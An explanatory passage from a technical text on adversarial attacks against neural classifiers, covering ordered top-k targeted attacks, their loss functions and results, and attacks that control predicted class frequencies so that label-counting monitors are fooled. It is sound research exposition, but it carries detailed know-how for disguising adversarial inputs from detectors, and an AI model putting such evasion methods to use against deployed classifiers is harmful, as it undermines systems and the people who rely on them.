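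An attack's measured success also depends on which photographs are tested. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 photographs from the same set of ImageNet images. Transfer success differed by up to 12.5 percentage points between samples. Photographs whose runner-up class was close behind the top class transferred more often and needed smaller perturbations. Leaving out the photographs with the closest and most distant runners-up cut the maximum difference to 7.6 points. A small difference in success between two published attacks may therefore come from the photographs, unless both tests used the same ones.

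### Choosing the third classes

Ordinary targeted attacks set only the top class and leave the rest of the ranking to the network and the loss. An ordered top-k attack, introduced by Zhang and Wu, sets the first k places. The attacker picks classes t_1 to t_k and looks for the smallest perturbation that gives

z_t1 > z_t2 > … > z_tk > every other logit

One of their two methods extends the Carlini-Wagner loss by adding up k penalties:

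Σ_{i=1..k} max(0, max_{j not in t_1…t_i} z_j − min_{j in t_1…t_i} z_j)

The penalty for i = 1 is positive if any class outranks t_1. The penalty for i = 2 is positive if any class other than t_1 and t_2 outranks either of them, and so on. All the penalties reach zero once the order is right, however the remaining classes are ranked.

The other method designs a probability for every class. It gives t_1 a logit of 10 and lowers the logit by 0.3 for each further place. Every remaining class gets a logit equal to the average similarity between its name and the targets' names, which lies between −1 and 1. The softmax turns these logits into a designed distribution u. Here is an example for k = 5, with the remaining logits taken as zero:

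| Class | Designed logit | Designed probability |
|---|---|---|
| Container ship | 10.0 | 0.33 |
| Ocean liner | 9.7 | 0.24 |
| Dock | 9.4 | 0.18 |
| Lifeboat | 9.1 | 0.13 |
| Fireboat | 8.8 | 0.10 |
| The other 995 together | 0 each | 0.015 |

The attack then minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the network's probabilities and the designed ones, D = Σ_j p_j log(p_j / u_j), along with the size of the perturbation. If logits could move freely, a small step of size η on the divergence would change logit j by

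−η p_j (log(p_j / u_j) − D)

Since D is the weighted average of log(p_j / u_j), a class's logit rises if its probability, relative to its designed share, is lower than average. Unlike the targeted losses discussed earlier, this one specifies how much probability each class other than the original and the target should get.

Zhang and Wu tested both methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with randomly chosen targets. The table gives average results on ResNet-50 with the larger computing budget, which allows 1,000 steps for each of nine settings of the loss:

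| Places set | Success, extended Carlini-Wagner | Success, designed distribution | L2 size, extended Carlini-Wagner | L2 size, designed distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 2.16 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 64.5% | 98.4% | 5.99 | 3.45 |

With the designed distribution, setting ten places takes a perturbation about seven times as large as setting one, but it is still small, at about 2.3 per colour value on the 0-to-255 scale if spread evenly. Computing time matters more than perturbation size. With only 30 steps per setting, the designed distribution succeeded on 80.7% of images for five places and almost none for ten. Random targets are probably a hard case, because shared features would tend to raise the probabilities of related classes, such as ships, together.

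Neither method worked well for 20 or more places. *QuadAttack* (2023) later reached 20 places by treating the ordering as a set of constraints in a quadratic program. It succeeded on two convolutional networks and two vision transformers, even when limited to 60 steps.

Attacks that choose all of the top five classes weaken any detector that looks for an odd pattern in the probabilities. After an ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack with the larger budget, the correct class was still among the top five on 87% of Zhang and Wu's images, and its average rank was 2.6. A detector might reasonably flag an image with container ship in first place and husky in second. An attacker who controls all five places can fill them with ships and docks instead. This also removes the correct answer for any system that acts on the top five predictions.

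Confidence was already a poor sign of how strongly an attack had changed an image, and the ranking of classes below the top one now looks unreliable too. Zhang and Wu did not test their images against a detector, so we don't know how well the disguise works. A detector could still use the features or the size of the logits, unless the attacker adds those to the loss too.

### Choosing how often each class appears

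A defender can also track how often the classifier predicts each label across many images. If trucks normally make up 5% of its predictions and suddenly make up 30%, something is wrong. Universal perturbations are especially easy to detect this way because they push many images into a few dominant labels.

Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions*, designed an attack that controls these frequencies. The attacker chooses a desired frequency for each class and builds a table T, in which the entry T_ij is the probability of turning an input of class i into class j. If p lists the original frequencies and q the desired ones, T has to satisfy

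Σ_i p_i T_ij = q_j, for every class j

A linear program finds such a table T while keeping the diagonal entries T_ii small, because T_ii is the probability that an input from class i keeps its correct label. For each new input, the attacker runs a targeted attack toward every class to find which are reachable within the size limit, then draws one of those at random using the probabilities in T.

An attacker can't always misclassify every image while keeping the frequencies of the predicted labels unchanged. Suppose a traffic camera's images are 60% cars, 30% trucks and 10% buses. Trucks and buses mislabeled as cars can make up at most 40% of all images, so at least 20% of all images must be cars that keep their correct label. This limit doesn't apply if no class makes up more than half of the inputs.

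Vadillo and colleagues tested the attack on short recordings of spoken commands rather than images. Their network sorted the recordings into 12 classes, and they tried 100 randomly generated sets of desired class frequencies. They compared four ways of building the table, which differ in how much information they use about which classes each input can reach. At the largest distortion limit, an attack could fool the network on 94.86% of recordings. Three of the methods fooled it on about 94.7%, and the fourth, which matched the desired frequencies most closely, on 87.8%. At the three largest limits, the methods that used information about reachable classes missed the desired frequency by less than 3 percentage points per class on average.

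The approach would take a lot of compute on ImageNet, because finding the reachable classes requires a targeted attack on each of the 999 wrong classes. An attacker could save time by trying only a few likely targets per image, but would then have less control over the frequencies.

Matching the usual label frequencies defeats a monitor that only counts labels, but Vadillo and colleagues point out that it makes no single adversarial input harder to detect. A defender could also have people label a random sample of the inputs, which would show that most of the classifier's labels were wrong even though the totals looked normal.
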